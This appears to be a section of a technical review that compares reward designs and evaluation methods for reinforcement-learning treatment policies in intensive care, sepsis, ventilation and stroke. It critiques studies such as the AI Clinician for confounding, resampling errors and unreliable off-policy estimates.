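Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two policies for sedatives and painkillers on their 47,144 intensive care stays. Every hour, each policy chose doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The reward for hour t was:

r(t) = − w_pain × (1/T) × (pain score at t / highest possible score) − w_death × D(t)

T is the length of the stay in hours. D(t) is 1 in the last hour if the patient died within 30 days of discharge, and 0 otherwise. The weight w_death was zero for the pain-only policy and ten times w_pain for the joint policy. Dividing by T limits the total penalty for pain over a stay to w_pain, so under the joint policy the penalty for a death is ten times the largest possible penalty for pain.

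Discounting narrows that margin. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the penalty for a death at the end of a ten-day stay is 0.9 × w_pain when viewed from the first hour, and the penalty for constant maximum pain is 0.38 × w_pain, a ratio of 2.4. For stays longer than about 15 days, the penalty for the pain is larger than the penalty for the death.

To compare the policies with actual care, Romero-Hernández and Camara gave each test patient an agreement score:

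C = 1 − (1/4T) × Σ |clinician's dose − policy's dose| / largest recorded dose of that drug

The sum runs over the four drugs and all T hours. If the opioid doses always differ by a tenth of the largest recorded dose and the doses of the other three drugs match, C is 1 − 0.1/4, or 0.975.

Agreement with the pain-only policy had a rank correlation of +0.119 with mortality, so patients whose treatment was closer to what it recommended died slightly more often. For the joint policy, whose reward also penalized death, the correlation was −0.316. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less recorded pain, and the association was stronger for the joint policy, so adding the penalty for death did not visibly reduce pain relief.

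Romero-Hernández and Camara trace the difference to patients with many other illnesses. As the number and severity of these illnesses rose, the pain-only policy moved towards more opioid and less propofol than clinicians gave, while the joint policy moved the other way. Neither policy received diagnoses as input, so both must have responded to signs of these illnesses in measurements and earlier doses. For one patient with a very high illness score, the joint policy recommended lower opioid doses than the clinicians gave, in line with guidelines for frail patients.

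This is good evidence for including death in the reward. Both policies received the same summary of the patient's history from a neural network trained partly to predict death, so the pain-only policy had information about the risk of dying. But its reward gave it no reason to avoid a dose that relieves pain today and contributes to a death next week. The comparison's main weakness is that the study reports only one trained policy for each reward, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

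The correlations cannot show that either policy would save lives, because doctors often give high doses of opioids to dying patients for comfort. Suppose that the dose has no effect on survival, and that 90 of 900 patients on low doses die, compared with 45 of 100 on high doses. Agreement with a policy of low doses for everyone would then have a correlation of −0.31 with mortality, and agreement with a policy of high doses for everyone would have a correlation of +0.31, even though neither policy would change the number of deaths.

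This is confounding by indication, which could affect both the training and the evaluation of the joint policy. Romero-Hernández and Camara list it among the limitations and call their findings preliminary.

### Four rewards for the same sepsis patients

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* compares four rewards on 25,370 stays in MIMIC-IV, using the same algorithm and settings for each. The first reward counts only survival or death. The second adds organ failure and blood lactate to that outcome, and the third instead adds an early warning score based on vital signs. For the fourth, a language model graded each stay's discharge summary from 1 (a rapid death) to 5 (a good recovery), and the researchers fitted a reward that gives a higher total to stays with better grades. Survival still counts in this reward because the two lowest grades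 are both deaths.

Ordinary off-policy evaluation cannot rank these policies, because each policy's return is in the units of its own reward. The researchers instead measured how far each patient's doses were from a policy's advice and related that distance to recorded outcomes, adjusting for age, severity and other illnesses. Each standard deviation of extra distance from the death-only policy's advice was associated with about 1.65 times the odds of death in hospital. The figure was about the same for the policy whose reward added organ failure and lactate, and 1.62 for the policy based on discharge summaries. On this measure, a more detailed reward made almost no difference to the link with mortality.

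Agreement with the discharge-summary policy was more strongly associated with days free of organ support, faster recovery from shock and lower doses of fluids and vasopressors. But all these outcomes depend partly on how much treatment a patient received. If a policy advises little vasopressor, the patients whose treatment differs most from its advice are those who received a lot, and by definition they have fewer days without the drug. A policy of never giving vasopressors could show the same advantage. The associations also appeared, more weakly, in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, where the same objection applies.

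### The same policies under different weights

Roggeveen and colleagues tested whether a policy that scores well under one reward still scores well when the reward's priorities change. They used hourly records from 1,118 admissions of ventilated COVID-19 patients in the Netherlands. Their reward combined hourly points for lung function with a final score for survival, length of stay and discharge destination. They multiplied the hourly points by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 and left the final score unchanged.

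In the supplement, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, the penalty for a death depends on its timing. For a death in intensive care, it is 300 points in the first 72 hours, 200 up to day 7, 100 up to day 28 and 200 after that. The penalty for a death on day 27 is therefore half that for a death on day 30, and the supplement gives no reason for this. Deaths after transfer to a ward have their own scale, which falls from 300 points to 10. Survivors earn up to 150 points for leaving intensive care quickly and up to 150 for going home.

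The weights change the goal considerably. Before weighting, a patient earns 3 points for every hour in which the ratio of arterial oxygen pressure to inspired oxygen fraction is above 300. A weight of 8 raises this to 24 points an hour, so 13 such hours more than offset the largest penalty for a death, ignoring discounting. At a weight of 0.25, offsetting that penalty takes 400 hours.

The printed formula also appears to reward worsening lungs. It penalises a rise of more than 20% in the oxygen ratio and rewards a fall. It also rewards an increase in dead space, the portion of each breath not involved in gas exchange. Both signs would be correct if the team calculated each change as the old value minus the new one, but the supplement doesn't define the change.

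Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models with different reward weights, network sizes and training settings. They took two policies from each model, one free to choose any setting and one that could move PEEP and the oxygen fraction only one step at a time. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well under the reward they were trained on. Only 9,635 of these (56%) still scored well under the other five weightings. Almost half of the promising results therefore depended on reward weights that the researchers could reasonably have set differently.

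This is a useful way to reject policies, but passing it is only weak evidence that a policy would benefit patients. All six weightings use the same components and the same records, so an error in either would affect every score. The test set held only about 335 admissions, and with so many candidates, some policies will score well by luck. One policy that did well under every weighting was biased against a particular combination of PEEP and high oxygen, and Roggeveen and colleagues thought this bias might disqualify it from clinical use. They did not report a policy trained on mortality alone, so their experiment cannot show whether the hourly points helped.

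Roggeveen and colleagues also suggest using the method in consultations. Some patients would put survival first and others quality of life, so a doctor could look for a policy that does well under each patient's priorities.

### Mortality as a check on the reward

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should use deaths to check a reward but leave them out of the reward. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very ill one may die despite excellent care, so training on deaths may reward or penalize decisions that made no difference. This is a real problem with small datasets. They also object that using an outcome known only later introduces hindsight. That objection is weaker, because every reward comes after the treatment it scores, and a finished policy can be used at the bedside without the reward.

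Researchers compared the medR reward with one that gives +100 for survival and −100 for death in intensive care. The three tasks were choosing fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 patients with sepsis, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and dialysis intensity for 857. Within each task, they kept the learning algorithm the same. They scored every policy by weighted importance sampling, using a separate reward written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. Scores closer to zero are better.

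| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Death only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Physiology only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Physiology and death | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The death-only policy had the worst score of any trained policy in both sepsis and ventilation. In dialysis it practically tied with medR, and both confidence intervals were more than 30 points wide. These scores measure how well each policy satisfied a reward written by a language model, which favors policies trained on similar rewards. They don't estimate deaths.

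Xu and colleagues also measured how often each policy chose the same treatment as the clinicians of patients who survived. In sepsis, the death-only policy matched 25.4% of these decisions and the medR policy matched 27.7%. In ventilation, they matched 19.8% and 24.2% respectively. This measure favours imitation, since a policy that copied every clinician would score 100% without improving care.

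A sample sepsis reward in the paper's appendix shows how easily a designer can set the penalty for treatment too high. It scores the patient's condition between 0 and 1 and multiplies the score by a factor that halves every 48 hours. The program receives the discounted change in this value and loses 0.0625 points for each hour at the lowest vasopressor dose. At the end of a 72-hour record, a perfect condition is worth 0.35 points, or 0.17 after discounting at 0.99 per hour. Giving the lowest dose for the first three hours subtracts 0.19 points. A program that maximised this reward would therefore withhold the drug even if the patient's survival depended on those three hours of treatment.

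Xu and colleagues rank candidate rewards by their correlation with survival, which may not reveal this fault. Sicker patients get more vasopressor and die more often, so penalizing the drug can improve a reward's correlation with survival. They report that medR's policies gave lower doses than policies trained on conventional rewards, and they regard this as a benefit. It may be, but their scores cannot show whether the lower doses reduce overtreatment or leave patients undertreated.

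### Ventilator-free days in place of deaths

Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, an earlier version of the study of six ventilator settings, give a clinical reason for not relying on mortality. Deaths depend heavily on the underlying disease, while time on the ventilator is more closely connected to how clinicians set it. Their hourly reward is:

r = share of measurements in a safe range − 1 + w × (ventilator-free days / maximum days)

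The share is a weighted average over seven measurements, including blood acidity, oxygen and blood pressure. The program loses one point an hour so that it cannot gain points by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator. The maximum is usually 28 or 30 days.

The researchers first tried giving the bonus for ventilator-free days once, at the end. A large weight made the safe ranges irrelevant, and a small one had little influence on early decisions, so they switched to an hourly bonus. But longer ventilation can then earn a larger total bonus, because the hourly bonus is multiplied by the hours on the ventilator. With a 28-day maximum, no discounting and a bonus weight of w, two days of ventilation earn 48 × 26/28 × w, or about 45w, while 14 days earn 168w. The hourly penalty works against this, and longer episodes did have lower Q-values in their results.

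The definition of ventilator-free days is a more serious weakness. If a patient dies within the period, Yousuf and colleagues count the days between leaving the ventilator and death instead of scoring zero. They wanted to distinguish patients who died after leaving the ventilator from those who died on it, but this reward can be higher for a patient who dies than for one who survives. For example, a patient who comes off the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 20 scores 15, while a survivor who needed it for 14 days scores 14.

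They compared their reward directly with a mortality reward, using records of 12,572 patients from three databases. They trained the same algorithm on their own reward, on a mortality reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and on the mortality reward plus the safe ranges. They tested whether episodes with more time in the safe ranges had higher Q-values. The correlation was 0.37 with their reward, −0.04 with the mortality reward alone and 0.04 with the mortality reward plus the safe ranges. The correlation between Q-values and episode length was almost the same for all three, between −0.31 and −0.33.

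The comparison shows that a penalty of 100 points can overwhelm the other terms in a reward. It is less informative about which reward is better, because Q-values trained mainly on safe ranges will naturally track those ranges. Yousuf and colleagues did not estimate how many patients would die under each of the three policies.

### Outcomes or physiology

The 2019 survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* calls a single reward at the end of treatment more reasonable than rewards based on short-term signals, because doctors can observe the real result only then. But it also cites work in which ignoring short-term signals, such as hourly blood pressure in sepsis, could keep a program from learning how treatments affect patients. Most of the healthcare studies it found on sparse rewards involved only three or four decisions, whereas the average admission in the Dutch study lasted 12.8 days,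 or about 307 hourly decisions.

Outcome rewards are less exposed to design mistakes, because a policy cannot earn them just by improving a clinical measurement. Nanayakkara, who proposed the survival Q-function as an alternative, still accepts that terminal rewards make sense as a clinical objective, though they give a program little to learn from.

Physiological rewards are easier to learn from, but some measures change without any change in the patient. Suppose a patient has an arterial oxygen pressure of 80 mmHg while breathing 50% oxygen, a ratio of 160. A nurse lowers the oxygen to 40%, and the next blood test is hours away. A program that carries the old pressure forward will calculate a ratio of 200, a 25% improvement, before anyone knows how the patient has responded. A reward based on that ratio would teach the policy to turn the oxygen down.

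The experiments do not settle the dispute, partly because most teams judged the rival reward by an outcome it left out. Xu and colleagues and Yousuf and colleagues judged death-only rewards by physiological measures, and Romero-Hernández and Camara judged a pain-only reward by deaths. In the sepsis comparison, which related all its policies to recorded deaths, the death-only reward did about as well as the more complex ones. These results favour keeping death in the reward, since there is no good evidence that removing it helps and the pain experiment suggests that leaving it out can be dangerous.

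A designer can keep a terminal reward for survival and add physiological terms through potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Xu and colleagues decline to do so because this would preserve the goal set by the terminal reward, and they do not think that survival alone is the right goal. More data cannot resolve this part of the disagreement because it is about what patients want.

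Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, accept only rewards whose policies perform close to past practice and can be evaluated with high confidence from existing records. They applied this rule to taking patients off ventilators. The rule would exclude many rewards that lead to extreme advice, but it could also exclude a good reward if the best treatment differs greatly from what doctors have done.

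Reward design still gets little research attention. In *Reward the Reward Designer* (2025), Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup called it the bottleneck for reinforcement learning in clinical care and argued that researchers should benchmark rewards and publish them as contributions in their own right. A fair benchmark would have to score every policy on the same outcomes, including deaths, rather than on any of the competing rewards.

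## Re-analyses and simulations that test the claimed gains

Researchers can test a claimed gain without treating anyone. They can repeat the analysis with other patients, time steps or rewards, or run the policy on simulated patients, for whom they can calculate the effect of any treatment. Several gains have shrunk or vanished under such tests, though some of the tests are also flawed.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

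The AI Clinician is the best-known policy in this field. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes how it chooses doses of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 dose combinations, then counted how often each treatment in each state led to each possible next state. They then used policy iteration, which calculates the Q-values of a policy, switches every state to its highest-valued action, and repeats both steps until no choice changes. The reward was given at the end and depended on survival at 90 days, with returns from −100 to +100.

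Weighted importance sampling estimated a higher return for the policy than for the clinicians. In a second database, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's advice. Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, described the work as an analysis of 96,000 American patients' records.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues disputed the result in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They built their own model from 5,366 patients in MIMIC-III, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed that under weighted importance sampling, a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the clinicians. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same with their own sepsis policy.

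Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-treatment policy scores well because the method discards everyone who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest patients. They argued that this can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians do. If the method had favoured healthy patients, they wrote, the AI Clinician would mostly have recommended no treatment.

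The first part of the reply is right, but it means that the scoring method can rank a terrible policy above real doctors. The second part does not settle the matter, because a policy's average doses do not show how much weight each test patient has in its score. Readers would need the weights. In Gottesman and colleagues' similar study, very few test patients had any weight.

Komorowski and colleagues also offered evidence that the policy stays close to ordinary practice. Clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. The average stay lasted about 14 steps. Even if clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment half the time at every step, only one 14-step stay in 16,384 would match the policy throughout.

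They defended their model of patients with a simulation. They generated 2.5 million artificial stays under the clinicians' policy, and 22.47% ended in death, compared with 22.5% of the real ones. The simulated stays averaged 14.51 steps and the real ones 14.42. This agreement is weak support for the model because the arithmetic nearly guarantees it. Simulated patients move from each state to the next in the same proportions as real patients did. If they also start in the same states, the same share must die and the average stay must be the same length, even if the 750 states describe patients poorly. The simulation shows that the program counted correctly, but it gives no evidence about treatments the clinicians did not choose.

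The two teams also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted more attention to short-term goals, such as keeping mean blood pressure above 65 mmHg. Komorowski and colleagues, who designed the AI Clinician, have the better case. They answered that trials of different blood pressure targets had found no difference in deaths, and that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation can worsen survival. In the ARMA trial, one of their examples, patients ventilated with large breaths had better blood oxygen at first, but more of them died.

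The re-analysis did not reproduce the AI Clinician, because it used a different model and a narrower group of patients. Komorowski and colleagues object that leaving out patients who never received a drug removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start one. The exchange therefore does not show that the policy would harm anyone, but the claimed gain still depended on importance weights and agreement analysis. Rhee notes that the original paper did not report fitted Q-evaluation. The AI Clinician's designers describe it as a proof of concept that is nowhere near ready for use on patients.

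### States and actions out of step

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps as too coarse. *Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, May 2026) shows that common preprocessing into such steps also misaligns states and actions.

If a researcher takes both the state and the action from the same time window, the averaged state already includes the drug's effect, but at the bedside the policy would have to choose the dose before that effect existed.

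The usual correction is to take the state from the previous window. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal until 8:00 and then falls, and a nurse starts noradrenaline at 9:00. With four-hour windows, the state for that dose comes from 4:00 to 8:00, when the pressure was normal. The fall appears in the next state, after the dose, so the program would learn that noradrenaline lowers blood pressure.

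Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens. They looked at intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV who were on insulin infusions, and found glucose readings followed by a change in the insulin rate. When the reading and the change fell in the same window, this correction reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases, and more often with longer windows. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

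Shorter time steps reduce these errors but make policies harder to evaluate. Sun and Tang, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays in MIMIC-III. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, and they did not discount returns in the evaluation, so a return can be read as a survival percentage. The clinicians' return was 94.09.

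Sun and Tang trained each policy with a method that allows only treatments clinicians gave reasonably often, and they estimated those frequencies in two ways. With the more stable way, estimated survival on hourly records was 96.3% for the two-hour policy and 93.3% for the eight-hour policy. On four-hour records, the estimates for the four policies ranged from 94.4% to 94.9%, and fitted Q-evaluation gave 95.30% for all of them. Sun and Tang conclude that time steps of one or two hours gave the best overall performance and stability, though the pattern changed with the other way of estimating treatment frequencies.

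That conclusion rests on an effective sample size of about 47, out of roughly 2,750 test patients, for the two-hour policy on hourly records. Among 47 patients, survival rates of 94.1% for clinicians and 96.3% for the policy correspond to about three deaths and two deaths, so the gain is equivalent to one death. The intervals around the fitted Q-evaluation scores are not reassuring either, because some do not contain their own estimate. For the one-hour policy on hourly records, the estimate was 94.38 and the interval ran from 94.69 to 94.90.

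Sun and Tang's model selection also shows how a policy can appear to improve survival because too few patients received matching care. Candidate policies with small effective sample sizes had estimated survival close to 100%, and the estimates fell as the sample size grew. Because 94% of patients survived, ten chosen at random would all have survived more than half the time. A researcher who picks the policy with the highest estimated survival will therefore tend to pick one that hardly any patient's care matched. They guarded against this by setting a minimum effective sample size, but chose the minimum by hand.

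### A trial on simulated diabetics

Researchers can't know a policy's true return from real patient records, so they can't tell whether a better score means a better policy. Frost and colleagues avoided this problem by using the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal studies for automatic insulin pumps.

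Frost and colleagues changed the simulator so that decisions came at irregular intervals, then trained a program inside it by trial and error until it controlled glucose competently. This program acted as the clinician and generated the records. The researchers made several copies of these records. One kept the original timing, one had a decision filled in every ten minutes, and the others were averaged into windows of two or four hours. They trained three algorithms on each copy: one that imitates the clinician and two offline methods, including conservative Q-learning. Finally, they tested every policy on the simulator's virtual patients.

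The two offline methods clearly beat the simulated clinician when trained on data with the original timing. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician whose decisions they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the unprocessed records. Results with two-hour windows were in between, but still no better than the clinician's.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the failure. On the averaged records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the clinician's for policies that only matched the clinician or did worse. On the unprocessed records, its predictions for the two offline methods were reasonably accurate. Averaging caused the errors by creating patient histories that never happened, such as glucose rising after extra insulin. An evaluation that uses the same averaged records overrates policies that exploit these false histories.

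Filling in a decision every ten minutes caused a different problem. A two-hour infusion at one rate became twelve separate decisions, so the program was trained as if it could change the dose every ten minutes. In the simulator, a dose chosen for ten minutes might continue for much longer. Fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate on these records, but most of the policies still failed to beat the clinician.

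Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original timing and adjusting the Bellman equation to it. If τ is the time until the next decision and R is the reward collected in the meantime, the equation becomes:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ^τ · Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten minutes, the next decision has a weight of 0.97 if it comes after half an hour and 0.79 if it comes after four hours. With this weighting, the program learns that some doses will run for hours before anyone reviews them. This takes little extra work, but of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data and only one explicitly modelled irregular timing.

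This is the most direct evidence that a harmful policy can pass a standard evaluation, but it does not show how large the error would be in sepsis or ventilation. Glucose responds to insulin within hours, the virtual patients have only one illness, and the reward measured glucose control, not death. The simulated intervals were also random, whereas nurses return sooner when a patient is getting worse. The timing of real measurements therefore contains information about severity that averaging would also remove, so the damage in real records could be greater. However, real patients have many more recorded measurements, which might make up for some of the loss.

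### Taking prognosis out of the reward

The next test keeps the timing the same and changes the reward. Rhee, an employee of the Korean medical AI company JLK, studied 44,894 stroke patients from 20 hospitals. They were not intensive care patients, and the policy made only two decisions for each, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. Both times it chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs, with or without a statin.

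The outcome was the modified Rankin Scale at three months, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The ordinary terminal reward was minus the score divided by six, with a further penalty for death and a bonus for an excellent recovery. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the learned policy would earn 0.0069 more reward than the doctors (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), or about 0.06 points on the scale. This benefit would be small even if it were real, but the low p-value makes it look reliable.

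Rhee suspected that the reward mostly measured how ill patients were on arrival. To remove this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's score from 743 characteristics recorded at admission, leaving out all treatments, and replaced the terminal reward with a residualised one:

r = −(actual score − predicted score) / 6

Suppose a severely ill patient with a predicted score of 4 ends at 3, and a mildly ill patient with a predicted score of 0.5 ends at 1. Without the bonus, their raw rewards are −0.50 and −0.17, so the second patient's treatment looks better. Their residualised rewards are +0.17 and −0.08, so the patient who did better than expected gets the higher reward.

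The penalty for early deterioration can be residualised in the same way. Rhee used a factorial design, testing every combination of the two changes to separate their effects. The table gives the policy's estimated gain over the doctors. The top right figure is calculated from the average effect and the interaction that Rhee reports.

| | Raw deterioration penalty | Residualised deterioration penalty |
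|---|---|---|
| **Raw terminal reward** | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| **Residualised terminal reward** | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

When both the terminal reward and the deterioration penalty were residualised, the gain was 0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is compatible with no benefit. Residualising only the terminal reward lowered the estimate by 0.0167, more than twice the fall of 0.0076 from residualising both, and made the policy look significantly worse than the doctors. The same patient data can therefore support a claim of benefit, harm or no difference, depending on the reward.

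#### What the correction corrects

Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding and treats it as separate from confounding in the choice of treatment, but the two seem more closely connected. The predicted score depends only on the patient's condition at admission, so subtracting it changes every policy's average return by the same amount. An exact calculation would therefore show the same difference between the policy and the doctors. If the difference shrinks, the most likely explanation is that the Q-values had not fully separated the effect of severity from the effect of treatment. The prediction model used 743 characteristics and the policy only 421, so subtracting the predicted score could correct for some that the policy's state left out.

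The main comparison does not isolate the effect of residualising the outcome, because the residualised reward also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for an excellent recovery, and Rhee trained a new policy for each reward. In a second comparison, neither terminal reward contains those extra terms. Among 35,744 patients with scores at one year, the gain was 0.0133 with the raw outcome (p = 0.001) and −0.0004 with the residualised one (p = 0.843). The dropped terms are therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall in the main comparison.

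The usual check, the E-value, did not detect the bias. The E-value, which Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated for vasopressin, measures how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result. For the gain of 0.0101 it was 18.37, which would normally mean that only an unrecorded cause with very strong links to both could be responsible. But severity was recorded, and it entered the estimate through the reward and an imperfect adjustment, which the E-value formula does not account for.

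Rhee's way of calculating the E-value also inflates it. The formula needs a ratio of risks, but Rhee divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential, which gives about 9.4. The result grows as the estimate becomes more precise, so a tiny effect in a large registry can have a huge E-value. Two other ways of computing the standard error gave E-values of 36 and 302 for the same gain. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives too high a value. The example therefore shows that a properly calculated E-value would have been irrelevant, but not that it would have been reassuring.

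#### The risk of removing a real effect

A model that predicts outcomes from admission data can lead researchers to underestimate a treatment's benefit. If doctors give a drug to nearly everyone with certain characteristics, the model's predictions for those patients will already include the drug's effect. Rhee estimated the size of this error by adding artificial treatment effects to the data and trying to recover them. An added improvement of 0.20 points was measured as 0.153, and the other tests also missed about a quarter of the added effect. A separate calculation put the underestimate at up to 27%.

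Rhee argues that this loss is too small to explain the result. If the first gain of 0.0069 had been entirely real, a 27% loss would have left 0.0050, but the estimate was 0.0033. However, that estimate's confidence interval, −0.001 to 0.008, includes 0.0050. The same loss would reduce the larger gain of 0.0101 to 0.0074, just below the upper limit of 0.0075 for the fully residualised estimate. Both loss estimates also concern only statins, not all six options. The data therefore show that the gain is not robust, but they can't exclude a small real gain.

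Other evidence in the registry is consistent with this. Rhee compared five families of algorithms under a common reward and found no clear gain from any of them. A direct analysis of 32,583 patients found no significant reduction in repeat strokes from any of the drugs compared, although reducing them is the drugs' main purpose.

The stroke study is a poor model of intensive care in that over 98% of the recorded characteristics did not change between the two decisions, so there was almost no sequence to learn from. But severity at admission also affects both treatment and death in intensive care, and studies there use raw survival as the reward. Repeating their evaluations with a residualised reward would take little work, and researchers would need to explain any gain that disappeared before anyone relied on it.

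### Ventilator policies on simulated lungs

A simulator of the body can test treatments that no doctor gave. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a policy that picks one of 13,440 combinations of five ventilator settings every two hours. The developers trained the policy on data from 11,585 patients in MIMIC, using conservative Q-learning and a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate each measurement to earlier ones. The program penalises untried treatments more heavily when its interpretation of the patient's history is uncertain.

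They then tested the policy on 98 digital twins, simulated patients whose lungs and circulation follow equations for airflow, gas exchange and blood flow. The starting values, such as lung stiffness, came from ranges fitted to patients at a hospital in Aachen. A twin counted as safely ventilated if its arterial oxygen pressure was at least 60 mmHg, its carbon dioxide pressure was at most 60 mmHg, and its peak airway pressure was at most 35 centimetres of water.

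| Policy | Return by fitted Q-evaluation | Estimated mortality | Twins within all safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 27% | 43.9% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 24% | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 19% | 34.7% |
| Transformer policy | 0.87 | 16% | 48.0% |

DeepVent came second in fitted Q-evaluation and last in the simulator. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only treatments that clinicians used reasonably often, also scored above the clinicians in fitted Q-evaluation but slightly below them on the twins. A fifth policy, with no restriction on untried treatments, kept only 22.4% of the twins within the limits. Its developers had already found that its Q-values were impossibly high for unfamiliar patients.

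The developers see the disagreement as a sign that evaluation on past records is unreliable. That may be true, but the two tests also measured different things. The return estimated from past records combined 90-day survival with improvements in a severity score and in driving pressure, while the simulator test measured blood gases and peak pressure. A policy could do well on one test and badly on the other even if the evaluation on past records were accurate. The twins also represented patients in Aachen, and the records came from Boston.

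The transformer policy's lead is small, at four simulated patients. The percentages correspond to 47 of the 98 twins for the policy and 43 for the clinicians. The published margins of error, about one percentage point, reflect variation between five runs, not the uncertainty from testing only 98 twins. The clinicians' choices in this comparison were derived from the Boston records, so no doctor was responding to the twins' blood gases.

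Such a test is best at finding faults without harming patients. If a policy lets carbon dioxide build up in simulated lungs that behave realistically, it will probably do so in real ones. A good result is weaker evidence, because the test covers only what the equations describe. These twins have lungs, a heart and blood vessels, but they do not develop infections, breathe out of sync with the ventilator or die, so the simulation can't confirm an estimated mortality of 16%. Even under the best policy, more than half of the twins were outside the safety limits.

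### Policies in other hospitals

DeepVent's poor result on the Aachen twins also points to a risk in moving a policy from one hospital to another. Doctors in Aachen set PEEP at 9 to 11 centimetres of water in 28 to 29% of the two-hour periods, and at 11 to 13 in about as many. The Boston clinicians usually kept it between 5 and 10, as did the transformer policy that learned from them. A policy can learn only about settings used at the hospital where it was trained, and a method that penalises unfamiliar treatments will carry that hospital's habits to the next one. This may partly explain why choosing treatments by Q-value brought no clear benefit when Pei and colleagues tested their American-trained network in Beijing.

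Whether a policy passes a test on outside data can depend on which hospitals are suitable for the test. The AI Clinician's second database held more than 3.3 million patients, but many of its hospitals did not record the running rate of infusion pumps. Komorowski and colleagues found over 10,000 different labels for noradrenaline prescriptions alone, and excluded any hospital whose data looked doubtful. This was sensible, since a policy can't be tested on doses nobody recorded. But the result therefore applies to hospitals with unusually good records, and the excluded hospitals could not have used the policy without changing how they keep records.

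Differences between hospitals can also make a policy look more beneficial than it is. In the stroke registry, the policy's estimated advantage was larger at hospitals where doctors agreed with it less, which would suggest that those hospitals had the most to gain from adopting it. Across the 20 hospitals, this correlation weakened from −0.495 to −0.026 under the residualised reward, so differences in how ill their patients were probably explain the pattern.

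Changes over time are harder to judge from this registry. Rhee trained a policy on patients from before a 2018 guideline change and found that it matched 65.4% of doctors' later decisions. Rhee takes this as confirmation that practice had shifted, but it is weak evidence, because a policy trained on the later patients did about as well, matching 62.1% of decisions in the acute phase and 71.3% at discharge.

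### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

In their re-analysis, Jeter and colleagues questioned a learned policy's advice using the case of a patient whose mean blood pressure was about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours while the clinicians hardly raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues objected to arguing from a single patient and suggested that something outside the record explained why the clinicians held back. They added that such a patient perhaps should not have been in the training data, but that they had not removed similar patients from their own.

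A decision to stop prolonging life would explain such a record. Suppose that among 100 patients with severe shock and very high lactate, doctors stop the vasopressor in 40 because their families have chosen comfort care. If the records omit the reason, a program that imitates clinicians will learn that they often stop the drug when lactate is very high. It may then recommend stopping it for a patient whose family wants full treatment.

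A program that maximises survival makes the opposite mistake, because the deaths that follow withdrawal make the drug look protective. Most offline methods seek a high return while staying close to recorded treatment, so which error dominates depends on how strongly the method holds the policy to past practice. Staying close to recorded treatment is the usual safeguard against untried doses, but it can make the policy more likely to copy withdrawal, because it treats common actions as safe and withdrawal is common in the records of dying patients.

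Researchers can look for signs that a policy has copied the withdrawal of treatment by changing one measurement in a patient's record and checking how the recommended dose changes. If lactate rises and everything else stays the same, the patient is in greater danger, so a policy meant to improve survival should not reduce the vasopressor. In an audit with MIMIC-III data, a transformer policy recommended lower doses as lactate rose. A second policy, built with conservative Q-learning and extra restrictions on its actions, responded as treatment guidelines advise. Passing this test is only partly reassuring, because restrictions written with the guidelines in mind can produce the right response to lactate while the policy's other advice remains untested.

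## Randomised trials and bedside tests

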